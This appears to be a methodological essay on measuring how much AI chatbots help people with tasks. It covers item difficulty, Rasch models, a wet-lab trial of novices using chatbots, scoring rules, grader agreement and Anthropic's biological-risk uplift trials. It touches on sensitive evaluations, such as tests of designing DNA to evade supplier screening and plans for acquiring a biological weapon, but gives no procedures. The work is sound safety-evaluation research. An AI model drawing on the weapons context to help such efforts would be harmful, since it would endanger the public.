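| Taxi claim with an unclear receipt | 7 | 13 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

The rent item works well. The foundation learns almost nothing about who is good at this from the addition mistake and the late grant spending, though the accountant may have written both items well. When only one person in 40 fails an item, or only one succeeds, its discrimination can be at most 0.05.

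The taxi claim is as difficult as the double rent payment, but the better volunteers miss it more often than the weaker ones. That usually indicates a faulty answer key. Perhaps the careful volunteers read the expenses policy and noticed that it allows the claim. The difficulty figure alone would not have revealed the problem, because a hard item need not separate people by proficiency, as *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out.

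Most researchers don't compare halves but correlate success on the item with the score on all the other items. Both methods give only rough estimates in small pilots. If an item's true correlation is 0.3, a pilot of 20 people could easily produce anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. A pilot of that size can identify a seriously flawed item, but it is too small for choosing between two decent ones.

The usual advice to throw out items that nobody gets right is harder to apply in uplift studies. The late grant spending looks useless if nobody finds it in a pilot without chatbots, but it may be the error that a chatbot helps people find. The foundation should pilot with both groups, but it should not keep items *because* the AI group did better on them, since that would bias the test toward the desired result.

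### Putting people and items on one scale

The share who get an item right depends on who took it. Accountants would find the double rent payment easy. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, deals with this by estimating the ability of each person and the difficulty of each item separately, on the same scale. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

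P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, and this time a higher b means a harder item. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two. It is 50% when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit higher than b, and 27% when θ is one unit lower.

The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally well. A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies the gap (θ − b) by a discrimination value for each item, so the chance of success rises more steeply with ability on items that discriminate sharply. Both models also assume that, once ability is accounted for, success on one item does not predict success on another. Scrolling by participants in Shen and Tamkin's study violated this assumption.

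Under the model, floor and ceiling effects make a benefit harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot raises every volunteer's effective ability by 0.8 units. A volunteer's chance of success then rises from 50% to 69% on a middling item, from 5% to 10% on a very hard one, and from 95% to 98% on a very easy one. The benefit is the same in each case, with an odds ratio of 2.2, but the observable difference is 19 percentage points on the middling item and only 5 or 3 on the extreme ones. A team that wants to detect a modest benefit should therefore aim for tasks that about a third to a half of the control group can do.

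### The Active Site trial

Probably the costliest example of misjudged difficulty in this field is the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions. Everyone received a four-hour lesson in using AI. Then a computer assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. When two newer models came out during the trial, the AI group got those too. Couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed those from the two groups together, so the staff who assessed them didn't know who had used AI.

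The first of the five tasks was a warm-up that tested whether participants could measure very small volumes of liquid. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. In the final task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the control group (6.6%) did.

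The planners had expected something very different. They chose the sample size using assumed success rates for each core task, and the assumptions and results compare as follows:

| Core task | Control, assumed | Control, actual | AI, assumed | AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
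| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners' prediction was furthest off for cloning. They expected AI to help most with this task, but it was the only one on which the AI group did slightly worse. In the chat logs, the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain the result.

Hong and colleagues write that growing cells proved much easier than anticipated. They had expected it to be hard because biologists normally learn sterile technique, and what healthy cells look like, from a mentor. Yet their sample-size calculation assumed that 53% of people without AI would succeed, and almost exactly that share did. The task was presumably easier than specialists generally believe, rather than easier than the calculation assumed. The calculation went wrong because of the other two tasks.

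The warm-up caused trouble almost at once. So few people passed it at first that on the second day the team introduced a looser mark, allowing errors of up to 10% instead of 5%, for moving on to the next tasks. Anyone who still hadn't met it by day 10 could move on regardless. The stricter mark for success on the warm-up itself stayed in place, and about four in five people in each group eventually reached it. (The team later lowered the mark for virus production as well, before it knew who had used AI.)

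Kelly and colleagues would prohibit changes to a measure during a study or, if one is unavoidable, have the team report results under both the old and new rules. Reporting both results works for a scoring rule but not for a rule about who may proceed, because nobody can know how people would have done on later tasks if the warm-up had held them back longer. The change applied to both groups, so it probably didn't favor either. Still, a short pilot of the warm-up with a couple of dozen novices would very likely have revealed the problem.

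Outsiders didn't judge the difficulty well either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the main outcome before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups are small and the differences between them aren't statistically significant, so the ranking may not hold up. But it fits a familiar pattern in which people who are good at a task forget how hard it was to learn, and it is a reason not to set difficulty by asking specialists.

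The result lowered forecasts of risk only slightly. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again, the median probability of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the control group, their median probability of such an outbreak was 0.7%. They didn't expect that result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030.

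### Five successes against ten

Suppose access to AI had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 76 people per group, the expected result would be about 5 successes in the control group and 10 in the AI group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the 15 successes at least that unevenly in the AI group's favor. That probability is about 14%, well above their 5% threshold, so even the result expected from a real doubling would not have been statistically significant. With 5 successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

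Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. The planners had aimed for 90%. Because so few control participants succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means slightly less than a doubling of the success rate, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The planned effect, a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, was an odds ratio of about 2.9. In the Rasch model, chatbots that helped as much as the planners hoped would produce that same odds ratio, but with so few control participants succeeding, the gap would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 22.

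Recruiting more participants would have solved this, but at great expense. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power takes about 350 people per group, each in a laboratory for eight weeks. Detecting a doubling from 30% takes about 43 people per group.

The trial therefore provides little evidence about moderate effects on the full sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large harm and a more than twofold benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point, noting that with about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can substantially change the result. It also attributes the low rate to the need to succeed at three tasks in a row. That is true, but if success on cloning and success on virus production had been unrelated, only one or two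 control participants would have completed the sequence. Five did, so the same few capable people seem to have succeeded at all three tasks.

Hong and colleagues did some pilot testing, but they report that both the pilot and the experts they consulted made the tasks look easier than they were. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A pilot of the whole sequence would have to be large, because with ten novices and a true success rate of 6.6%, there is a 50% chance of seeing no successes. Piloting one task at a time is more efficient. If ten novices had tried the cloning task under trial conditions, the chance of two or fewer succeeding would have been about 73% at the rate that actually occurred and under 2% at the rate the planners assumed. Ten people working for several weeks is not a trivial expense, but it is small compared with a trial of 153 people.

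The warm-up had the opposite problem. Because 78% of the control group passed, the AI group's pass rate could have been at most 22 percentage points higher, and it was 82%. Such a ceiling would be a serious problem in a main outcome, but it matters less when the task is only a gate to the others.

### Scoring the steps in between

When few people finish a task, a team can still measure how far each person got. The foundation could record whether a volunteer put both records in date order, paired the entries and flagged an unpaired one, even if the volunteer never worked out what had happened to the money. More people reach these early steps, so a difference between groups is more likely to show.

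Hong and colleagues preregistered one intermediate milestone per task. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached it in growing cells (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). In virus production, ten people in each group reached it. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the milestones came late enough in each task that many participants never came close to reaching them.

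The team then broke the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 finer steps, beginning with whether a participant reported starting the task. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22, all except finishing the cloning task. (The figure in Active Site's summary, which seems to count the steps differently, is 16 of 17.) In a statistical model of the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The team also pooled the final results of all five tasks in another model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

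The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps within each task are nested. Everyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the third. If the AI group starts a task with ten more people and both groups then lose the same fraction at every step, the AI group stays ahead throughout without any further help from the AI. If each step were a separate coin toss, the odds against a result this lopsided would be more than 100,000 to one. But the 22 comparisons are closer to four, one for each task, and even those four involve the same people.

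The result also depends on which steps a team counts. For virus production, the list of 22 includes a step similar to the registered milestone but with a much lower threshold. The groups tied on the registered milestone, but the AI group was ahead on the looser step. There's no sign that anyone chose the threshold to produce that result, and a lower one makes sense when so few people get far. But a reader can't tell how the count would look under other reasonable choices.

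Results chosen after a team has seen its data deserve less trust, because the team can pick from many steps, thresholds and subgroups, and some will show an effect by chance. If an AI has no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. In the Active Site trial, the only significant difference in task completion came from leaving out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among those who remained, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the control group (p = 0.025). Among everyone assigned, the p-value was 0.059. The team had planned this comparison, but it also ran several others without adjusting for their number, and leaving out dropouts weakens the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups.

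Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the step-by-step findings exploratory. The findings seem to me to be evidence of a modest benefit, though too small to be sure of, and a good reason to register the same 22 steps in advance next time. Even if the steps are registered, early ones can't replace the final outcome. Requesting materials sooner is progress, but the AI group was no quicker than the control group to request the *correct* ones for cloning.

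### Letting an AI draft the items

Writing items takes experts so long that teams are tempted to have a language model do it. The best field evidence on the quality of such items comes from education. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied them with nearly 1,700 students in 91 American college classes. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from each course's materials and judged them, repeating this until 20 had passed. A last round of judging removed questions with disputed answers and kept the ten hardest. About 1,200 students took these tests. The other 500 or so, all in statistics classes, took questions that human experts had written for a standardized exam. Every student had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of term, which let the researchers put all the items on one scale.

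The AI's items discriminated about as well as the experts' items, with averages of 1.3 and 1.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI's items were clearly easier, though. Students got 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the experts' items. At the ability level where each test worked best, reliability was 0.79 for the AI's tests and 0.72 for the experts'.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Isley and colleagues didn't assign the tests at random, and the experts' questions covered only statistics, while the AI's covered subjects from chemistry to programming. The AI also had each course's syllabus, whereas the experts had written for high-school students in general. The study does show that AI-drafted items can work in real classrooms, which few others had checked. Isley and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers, most of which did not analyze the items statistically,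 and two small studies with conflicting results on whether AI items discriminate slightly better or slightly worse than human ones.

Other evidence suggests that the main risk is a ceiling effect. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports that 17 exam items written by OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average difficulty of −4.31 and an average discrimination of 0.75, which it calls broadly comparable to human-written tests. If zero on the difficulty scale represents the average student, as is usual, that student would get a typical item right about 96% of the time. Such a test would be close to useless for an uplift study because the control group would have almost no room to improve. Isley and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same problem even though they had told the model to keep its hardest questions. Newer models may well be better at hitting a target difficulty, but a team would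 have to check this.

An AI-written version of an existing instrument may also measure something slightly different from the original. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) compared a psychological questionnaire with versions written by ChatGPT.

*Human- vs. AI-generated tests* found that the versions differed in how their items grouped together and how much they revealed about people at different levels, even where it could match an AI item to an original one.

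A team also can't skip the pilot by asking a model how the items will perform. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* compared models' judgments with how well real reading-test items separated stronger students from weaker ones, and found that the models judged this poorly. Earlier studies that used models as simulated students reported that the models don't make the same mistakes as people.

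Isley and colleagues' procedure dropped any question on which the AI judge disagreed with the answer key. That is a sensible way to remove bad keys from an exam, but in an uplift study where the same model later helps the participants, it also removes questions that the model tends to get wrong. This inflates the measured uplift, much as removing searchable questions did for the virology test. A team that uses AI-drafted items should at least draft them with a different model from the one participants will use and have human experts write the answer keys independently.

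## Scoring rules and graders

Suppose the foundation's 200 volunteers have handed in their notes. Somebody still has to turn each page into a score, and there are several defensible ways to do it. The foundation set its pass mark at nine points out of twelve, and 60% of the AI group passed against 30% of the control group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, other pass marks would have given roughly these results:

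| Pass mark | AI group | Control group | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 1.4 |
| Nine of twelve | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 2 |
| Strict | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4 |

The volunteers' work is the same in every row, and only the pass mark changes. A foundation that chose its pass mark after seeing the scores could report that the chatbot made volunteers either 4 times or only 1.4 times as likely to pass. A careful team therefore registers the pass mark and the rest of the scoring rule in advance.

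### Pass marks on physical measurements

The Active Site trial relied mostly on machine measurements rather than graders' opinions. Machines counted living cells, read DNA sequences and measured how much virus a sample contained, but Hong and colleagues still had to decide how good a sample had to be to pass.

The cloning task was scored against two thresholds. A participant reached the milestone by making one of the two required DNA products with no more than ten errors in the regions that mattered. Success required both products, with no errors except those on a list of permitted variants. The AI group was slightly ahead on the milestone and slightly behind on success. Chance could easily explain both differences, but a reader who saw only one of them would think the direction of the effect was more certain than it was.

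Some of the original pass marks were too high for reasons unrelated to the participants' skill. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, the team cut the required amount of DNA to a fifth to match what the purification kit could deliver. After the trial, it also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth, because it had given participants only small volumes of material. It set the new mark at what its own staff could achieve. This was a sensible correction, but staff could have tried the task with the same supplies before the trial.

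A limit that every reading has to meet is also stricter than it sounds. The warm-up required participants to be within 5% on every dilution they prepared. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each reading within that limit would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Pass marks can change from one report to the next, too. Anthropic runs an automated test of whether a model can design DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic required the model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, and gave no reason alongside the new definition. The label therefore means different things in the two cards,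 and a result that counted as high concern under the old rule might fall far short under the new one. Neither model came close to the new mark.

### Partial credit

When a question has several right answers, a team can require the exact set or give credit for near misses. Zhang and colleagues did both on the Virology Capabilities Test and two similar tests. Under the exact rule, novices with AI got 27.7% of the virology questions right and novices without it got 5.1%, a ratio of 5.4. The other measure was edit distance, the number of ticks a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. If statements A, C and D are correct, someone who ticks only A and C has an edit distance of 1, and so does someone who ticks A, C, D and E.

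The AI group also did better on edit distance at every point where participants had to give an interim answer. The scoring rule therefore affects the apparent size of the benefit, but not the conclusion that AI helped. On a question with seven independent statements, someone who is right about each 65% of the time will get the whole question right 4.9% of the time (0.65⁷). At 83% per statement, this rises to 27%. The fivefold gap is about what one would expect if AI had raised accuracy on single statements from 65% to 83% (guessing gives 50%).

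The better scoring rule depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. All-or-nothing scoring seems right for a procedure that one wrong belief would ruin, but it loses a lot of information when the goal is to estimate how much people know.

Graders of longer work use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Its designers face the same choice between adding up the points and making some criteria essential. If the points are added up, a volunteer who misses the double rent payment can make up for it with well-organized notes. Missing an essential criterion fails the whole piece, however good the rest is.

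### Recoding one step of the Active Site trial

Early in the cloning task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and pick a method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, and a chatbot ought to be good at it. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones under the original coding. Only 12 (21% of the 56) then made the correct products, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. That fitted the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice.

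In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They found that many of the 56 participants had ordered several pieces, including the correct ones. Under a standard that counts this as a correct choice, someone who ordered the entire bank would also have chosen correctly. So they used the participants' laboratory notebooks to recode each person by the pieces and method used in the last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

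| Outcome for the 60 who requested materials | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Right choices, no correct product | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

Both columns show the same number of successes, but they differ in the step at which people appear to have failed. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 failures came after a correct choice, compared with 17 under the new coding. With the new coding, the success rate at the hands-on step becomes 12 out of 29, or 41%.

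Rodriguez and colleagues write that the rate could be "as high as" 41%. The caution is justified because, as they point out, nobody can know whether the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway. People who choose well are probably more careful in general. If none of the 31 would have succeeded even with the right pieces and method, the rate for all 60 would be 20%, close to the original rate.

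Coding the last attempt probably raises the figure too. Someone who used the right pieces but spoiled the reaction might conclude that the pieces were wrong and switch to others. That person would not be counted among the 29, even though clumsy bench work caused the first failure. Nobody who succeeded can be excluded in this way. The numbers are also small, and treating the 29 as a random sample gives a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

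The recoding removes much of the evidence that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in this task, but it doesn't show that the hands-on part was easy. Of the 29 people who had made the right choices, 17 still failed, though some may have run out of time. These figures cover only the AI group, so finding out whether people with chatbots chose better or worse than people with internet search would require recoding the control group in the same way.

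Rodriguez and colleagues trace part of the problem to bad advice in the chat transcripts, of a kind that they say newer models no longer give. Hong and colleagues had noticed such advice too, and the recoding adds an estimate of how many people ended up with the wrong materials. (The two teams weren't strangers. Hong and colleagues thank staff of SecureBio and RAND for help with the original trial, including one of the people who later reanalyzed it.)

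The original rule is a reasonable way to measure whether participants had what they needed within reach, since people with unlimited attempts may well order spares. It is misleading as a measure of whether they knew what to use. To catch this kind of problem before a study, researchers can ask how a participant who lacked the ability could still satisfy the rule. In this case, about a minute of thought would have shown that such a participant could simply order everything.

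### When graders disagree

Notebooks and written plans require judgment, so a team should have at least two graders mark the same work independently. The obvious check is to count how often they agree, but this count is misleading when nearly everyone fails. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 4 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 86 |

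They agree on 90 answers, which sounds excellent. But each of them passed only nine. If both had handed out their nine passes at random, they would still have agreed on most answers, because most would have failed twice:

expected agreement = (0.91 × 0.91) + (0.09 × 0.09) = 0.836

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

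kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the answers had been good enough to pass, and the graders had agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails but still disagreed on 10 answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Some statisticians consider kappa unfair because it falls when an outcome is rare, even if the graders are just as careful. In uplift studies the low kappa seems justified, because the rare passes decide the result. Of the 14 answers that at least one grader passed, the two agreed on only four. The pass rate is 4% if an answer needs both graders to pass it, 9% if the team relies on either grader alone, and 14% if one pass out of two is enough. Readers can calculate these rates themselves if a study reports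 how many answers both graders passed, only the first passed, only the second passed, and both failed.

For rubrics with many points, researchers use statistics related to kappa, such as weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation, which treat a ten-point disagreement as more serious than a one-point disagreement. They should calculate any such statistic separately for the AI group and the control group. If the AI group's answers are much better overall, graders can agree well across all the answers just by scoring the AI group higher, even if they disagree about nearly everything within each group.

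High agreement between graders doesn't prove that their marks are right, because two graders who share a bias toward confident writing will also agree with each other.

### Hiding the group from the graders

Graders who know that an answer came from the AI group may score it higher because they expect AI to help, or lower because they disapprove of it. The usual remedy is blinding, or keeping graders from knowing who was in which group. This was fairly easy in the Active Site trial because participants submitted tubes of cells under secret codes, and cells have no writing style that could reveal the group. In a related precaution, Zhang and colleagues gave the staff who ran their sessions no answer keys for the unpublished tests and showed them no results until data collection had ended.

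Graders can still pick up clues about who used AI after names are removed from written work. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and somewhat less clear. The share containing explicit step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 10% of control answers and 32% of AI-group answers contain such a list. A grader who guesses that every answer with a list came from the AI group will be right for about 76% of those answers (32 / 42).

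A team can test its blinding by asking graders to guess which group each answer came from. If half the answers come from each group and graders guess 65 out of 100 correctly, that is well above chance, and the blinding has partly failed. It's better to remove clues to the group before grading. The foundation could give volunteers a form with one line per error, with space for the entry, the correct figure and a reason of at most 20 words. This leaves much less room for a chatbot's style to show and makes grading quicker. Asking another AI to rewrite all the answers in a uniform style is riskier, since it may correct mistakes without anyone noticing.

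Writing style can also affect marks directly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives an example from a test of models working alone. The model scored 0.77 on one long virology task, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, although an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small sub-steps that earn points on the rubric, and it didn't believe that the model had become less capable. Control participants can likewise lose marks by leaving out steps that seem obvious, while a chatbot tends to spell out every step, including ones its user would never have thought of.

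Telling participants how much detail to give would help, and so would deducting points for false statements.

### AI graders

Expert time is expensive, so teams increasingly consider using a language model to grade answers. Unlike human graders, a model can also read thousands of answers without fatigue.

Zhang and colleagues used AI models to label participants' written answers for qualities such as confidence and the correction of major errors. By this measure, AI access raised the rate of major error correction by 37 percentage points, with a very wide 95% interval of 6 to 67. The models labeled the answers without information about who had used AI, but if they counted a chatbot's habit of announcing corrections as error correction, part of that difference may be a difference in style.

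To support using AI this way, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot by Wang and colleagues, which found AI-assisted sorting of interview-style text into themes to be sound. Sorting text into themes tolerates more error than deciding whether a technical plan would work. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Saito and colleagues, in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may have less of this bias, but it is the bias to test for in a study where one group writes longer answers.

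Anthropic warns that some of the automatic scoring in its DNA design test may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test. It had already dropped a set of computational biology tasks, partly over concerns about how the scorer worked, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

None of these results measures how well an AI grader agrees with experts about work by people in two groups, which is what an uplift study needs. Even a good overall figure would not be enough, because the grader's error rate can differ between the groups. Suppose that 30% of the answers in each group deserve to pass, so the AI made no difference. An AI grader passes all of those, but it also passes 5% of the bad answers from the control group and 15% of the bad answers from the AI group, because the latter are more fluent. The control group's pass rate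 is then 33.5% and the AI group's is 40.5%, an uplift of 7 percentage points that doesn't exist. Yet the grader agrees with perfect experts on 93% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.84, which most researchers would accept without checking further.

To correct this, experts can mark a random sample of answers from each group, and the team can compare the AI grader's marks with theirs separately for each group. The team can then subtract the error it finds. Removing 10.5 points of undeserved passes brings the AI group's pass rate from 40.5% back to 30%. With 50 expert-marked answers per group, though, the estimate of that error would be uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, which is more than the false uplift. Experts therefore have to mark many answers, and for a trial with a few dozen participants they might as well mark them all.

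An AI grader from the same model family as the chatbot under study may share the chatbot's mistakes. It would then mark some of the chatbot's wrong answers as correct, and the AI group would get credit for them.

### Written plans in Anthropic's system cards

Several AI companies base safety decisions partly on what graders make of written plans. Anthropic has published more than most about its trials of this kind, which makes them a useful case. In the earlier ones, participants drafted a plan for a hypothetical acquisition of a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Anthropic describes the graders as biodefense experts with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that they came from the consulting firm Deloitte. More recent trials have varied a good deal:

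| Trial | Participants | Graders | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans | Groups of 8 to 10, with and without AI | Deloitte | Detailed rubric |
| Laboratory protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with internet only | Not stated | 96 points and 18 critical failures |
| Catastrophic scenarios, Mythos Preview | 10, all with AI | Several outside experts | How much the AI helped, and whether the plan would work |
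| Crop disease strategies, Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | The same graders for every team | Several measures, including innovation |

The protocol trial for Mythos Preview has the most explicit scoring rule. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete virology protocol. Graders awarded up to 96 points and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but that nobody in any group produced a complete one.

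Whether the trial shows uplift depends on the scoring rule. If a protocol counts only when it would work as written, every group scores zero and there is no uplift. If having fewer failures counts as progress, there is clear uplift. Counting failures makes sense if the person carrying out the protocol can find and fix a few of them along the way, but much less sense if that person is a novice who can't.

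Anthropic had said that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures, 10% of the 18 possible, notable. If failures were independent and equally likely, about 15% of protocols at that level would have no critical failures (0.9¹⁸). At the level the Mythos Preview group reached, fewer than 1% would have none. The threshold is therefore some way below anything the trial observed, but much looser than requiring most plans to work.

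The differences between models are harder to interpret. An earlier group of ten with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. This gap more likely comes from the small size of the groups, or from the extra day over which the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours, than from the older model being more helpful. A difference of about one failure from either cause would be a large part of the 1.3 that separates Opus 4.5 from Mythos Preview.

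Graders' mistakes could matter just as much. A grader who wrongly fails one sound step in twenty would find, on average, 0.9 critical failures in a perfect protocol, halfway to the notable mark. Anthropic's description of this trial doesn't state who graded the protocols, how many graders there were, whether they knew which participants had used AI, or how well they agreed. The company has good reasons to keep the rubric secret, but it could publish these details without helping anyone build a weapon.

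Anthropic also asks experts to try to develop dangerous scenarios with a model and then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). For Mythos 5.1, two of the three chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and the third gave it 0. The average of 2 matches none of their ratings. Because each expert rated a different scenario, the third may have been a stricter grader, chosen a harder problem or been worse at using AI, and the ratings can't show which. Measuring agreement would require several experts to rate the same scenario. The experts also rated scenarios they had developed themselves, and people who have spent hours on a plan are not the best judges of whether it would work.

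In the crop disease exercise, the same graders rated every team, which solves part of this problem. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others. Anthropic concludes that the AI largely made up for the missing expertise. That may well be right, but a grading scale that was too coarse would produce the same result. To rule this out, the organizers could slip in a few plans that specialists and generalists wrote without AI. If the graders couldn't tell those apart either, the exercise would be weak evidence of what the AI contributed.

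An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" stands for chemical and biological), accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably doesn't reach the company's higher danger threshold. It objects to how much the conclusion depends on the subjective judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with no sign that anyone outside the company checked the assessment. It recommends recruiting more experts and giving an independent assessor access to the unpublished evidence. More experts would help most if some of them graded the same plans, because without that overlap the company couldn't measure how reliable their judgments are.

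## How many tasks and people a stable score needs

Disagreement between graders is one of several reasons why a study might get a different result if the team ran it again. For the accounts test, the main ones are:

- The person. By luck, the computer may put more of the naturally careful volunteers in one group.
- The task. A volunteer who used to process expense claims will do well on those and perhaps badly on the grant report.
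- The grader. One accepts "the rent looks wrong" and another insists on the correct figure.
- The occasion. Someone arrived late and flustered.
- The model. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so two volunteers who type the same question can get different answers.

A test meant to rank people should detect real differences in their ability, and these differences count as signal in the reliability formula. When a study compares two group averages, the same differences make it harder to distinguish the chatbot's effect from chance. More volunteers reduce this problem, and so does a baseline test. If scores on the foundation's arithmetic exercise correlate at 0.6 with scores on the accounts, adjusting for the arithmetic scores removes 36% of the variance (0.6²), and the foundation needs about a third fewer volunteers.

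Random variation in the model's answers affects only the AI group. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the long virology exercise, they ran each model ten times on every part and averaged the scores. A participant who asks a question once gets a single answer, which may be better or worse than the model's average.

### Estimating reliability

The cheapest estimate comes from internal consistency, the degree to which people who do well on one item also do well on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, after the same Lee Cronbach who helped define constructs. For a test with k items,

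alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the totals spread out and the higher alpha is. Suppose each of the twelve planted errors is found by half the volunteers. Each item then has a variance of 0.25, and the twelve variances add up to 3. If the total scores have a variance of 9, alpha is 12/11 × (1 − 3/9), or 0.73. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops rating scales for people who work with AI, gives the customary labels: 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, and anything under 0.6 is poor.

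Alpha can overstate reliability because it comes from a single sitting. A volunteer with a headache does worse on all twelve items, which makes the item scores more correlated and raises alpha, even though the headache is noise. Items that give away each other's answers also raise alpha.

A team can include the headache by testing the same people again on another day and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation, called retest reliability, also reflects the chatbot's randomness, since people get fresh answers the second time. But volunteers will remember the double rent payment, so the foundation would need a second folder that is equally hard. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether talking to a language model shifts people's values, shows how to check this. Before the main experiment, 100 people answered all 57 items of a questionnaire. The researchers then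 checked that its three blocks of questions gave similar average scores and ranked people in a similar order.

The pilot checks that Kelly and colleagues recommend produce separate numbers for internal consistency, retest reliability and grader agreement, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Generalizability theory does so by splitting the variance of scores into parts. The team has several people do several tasks, has more than one grader mark everything, and estimates how much each source contributes. With t tasks and g graders,

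reliability = P / (P + PT/t + PG/g + E/(t × g))

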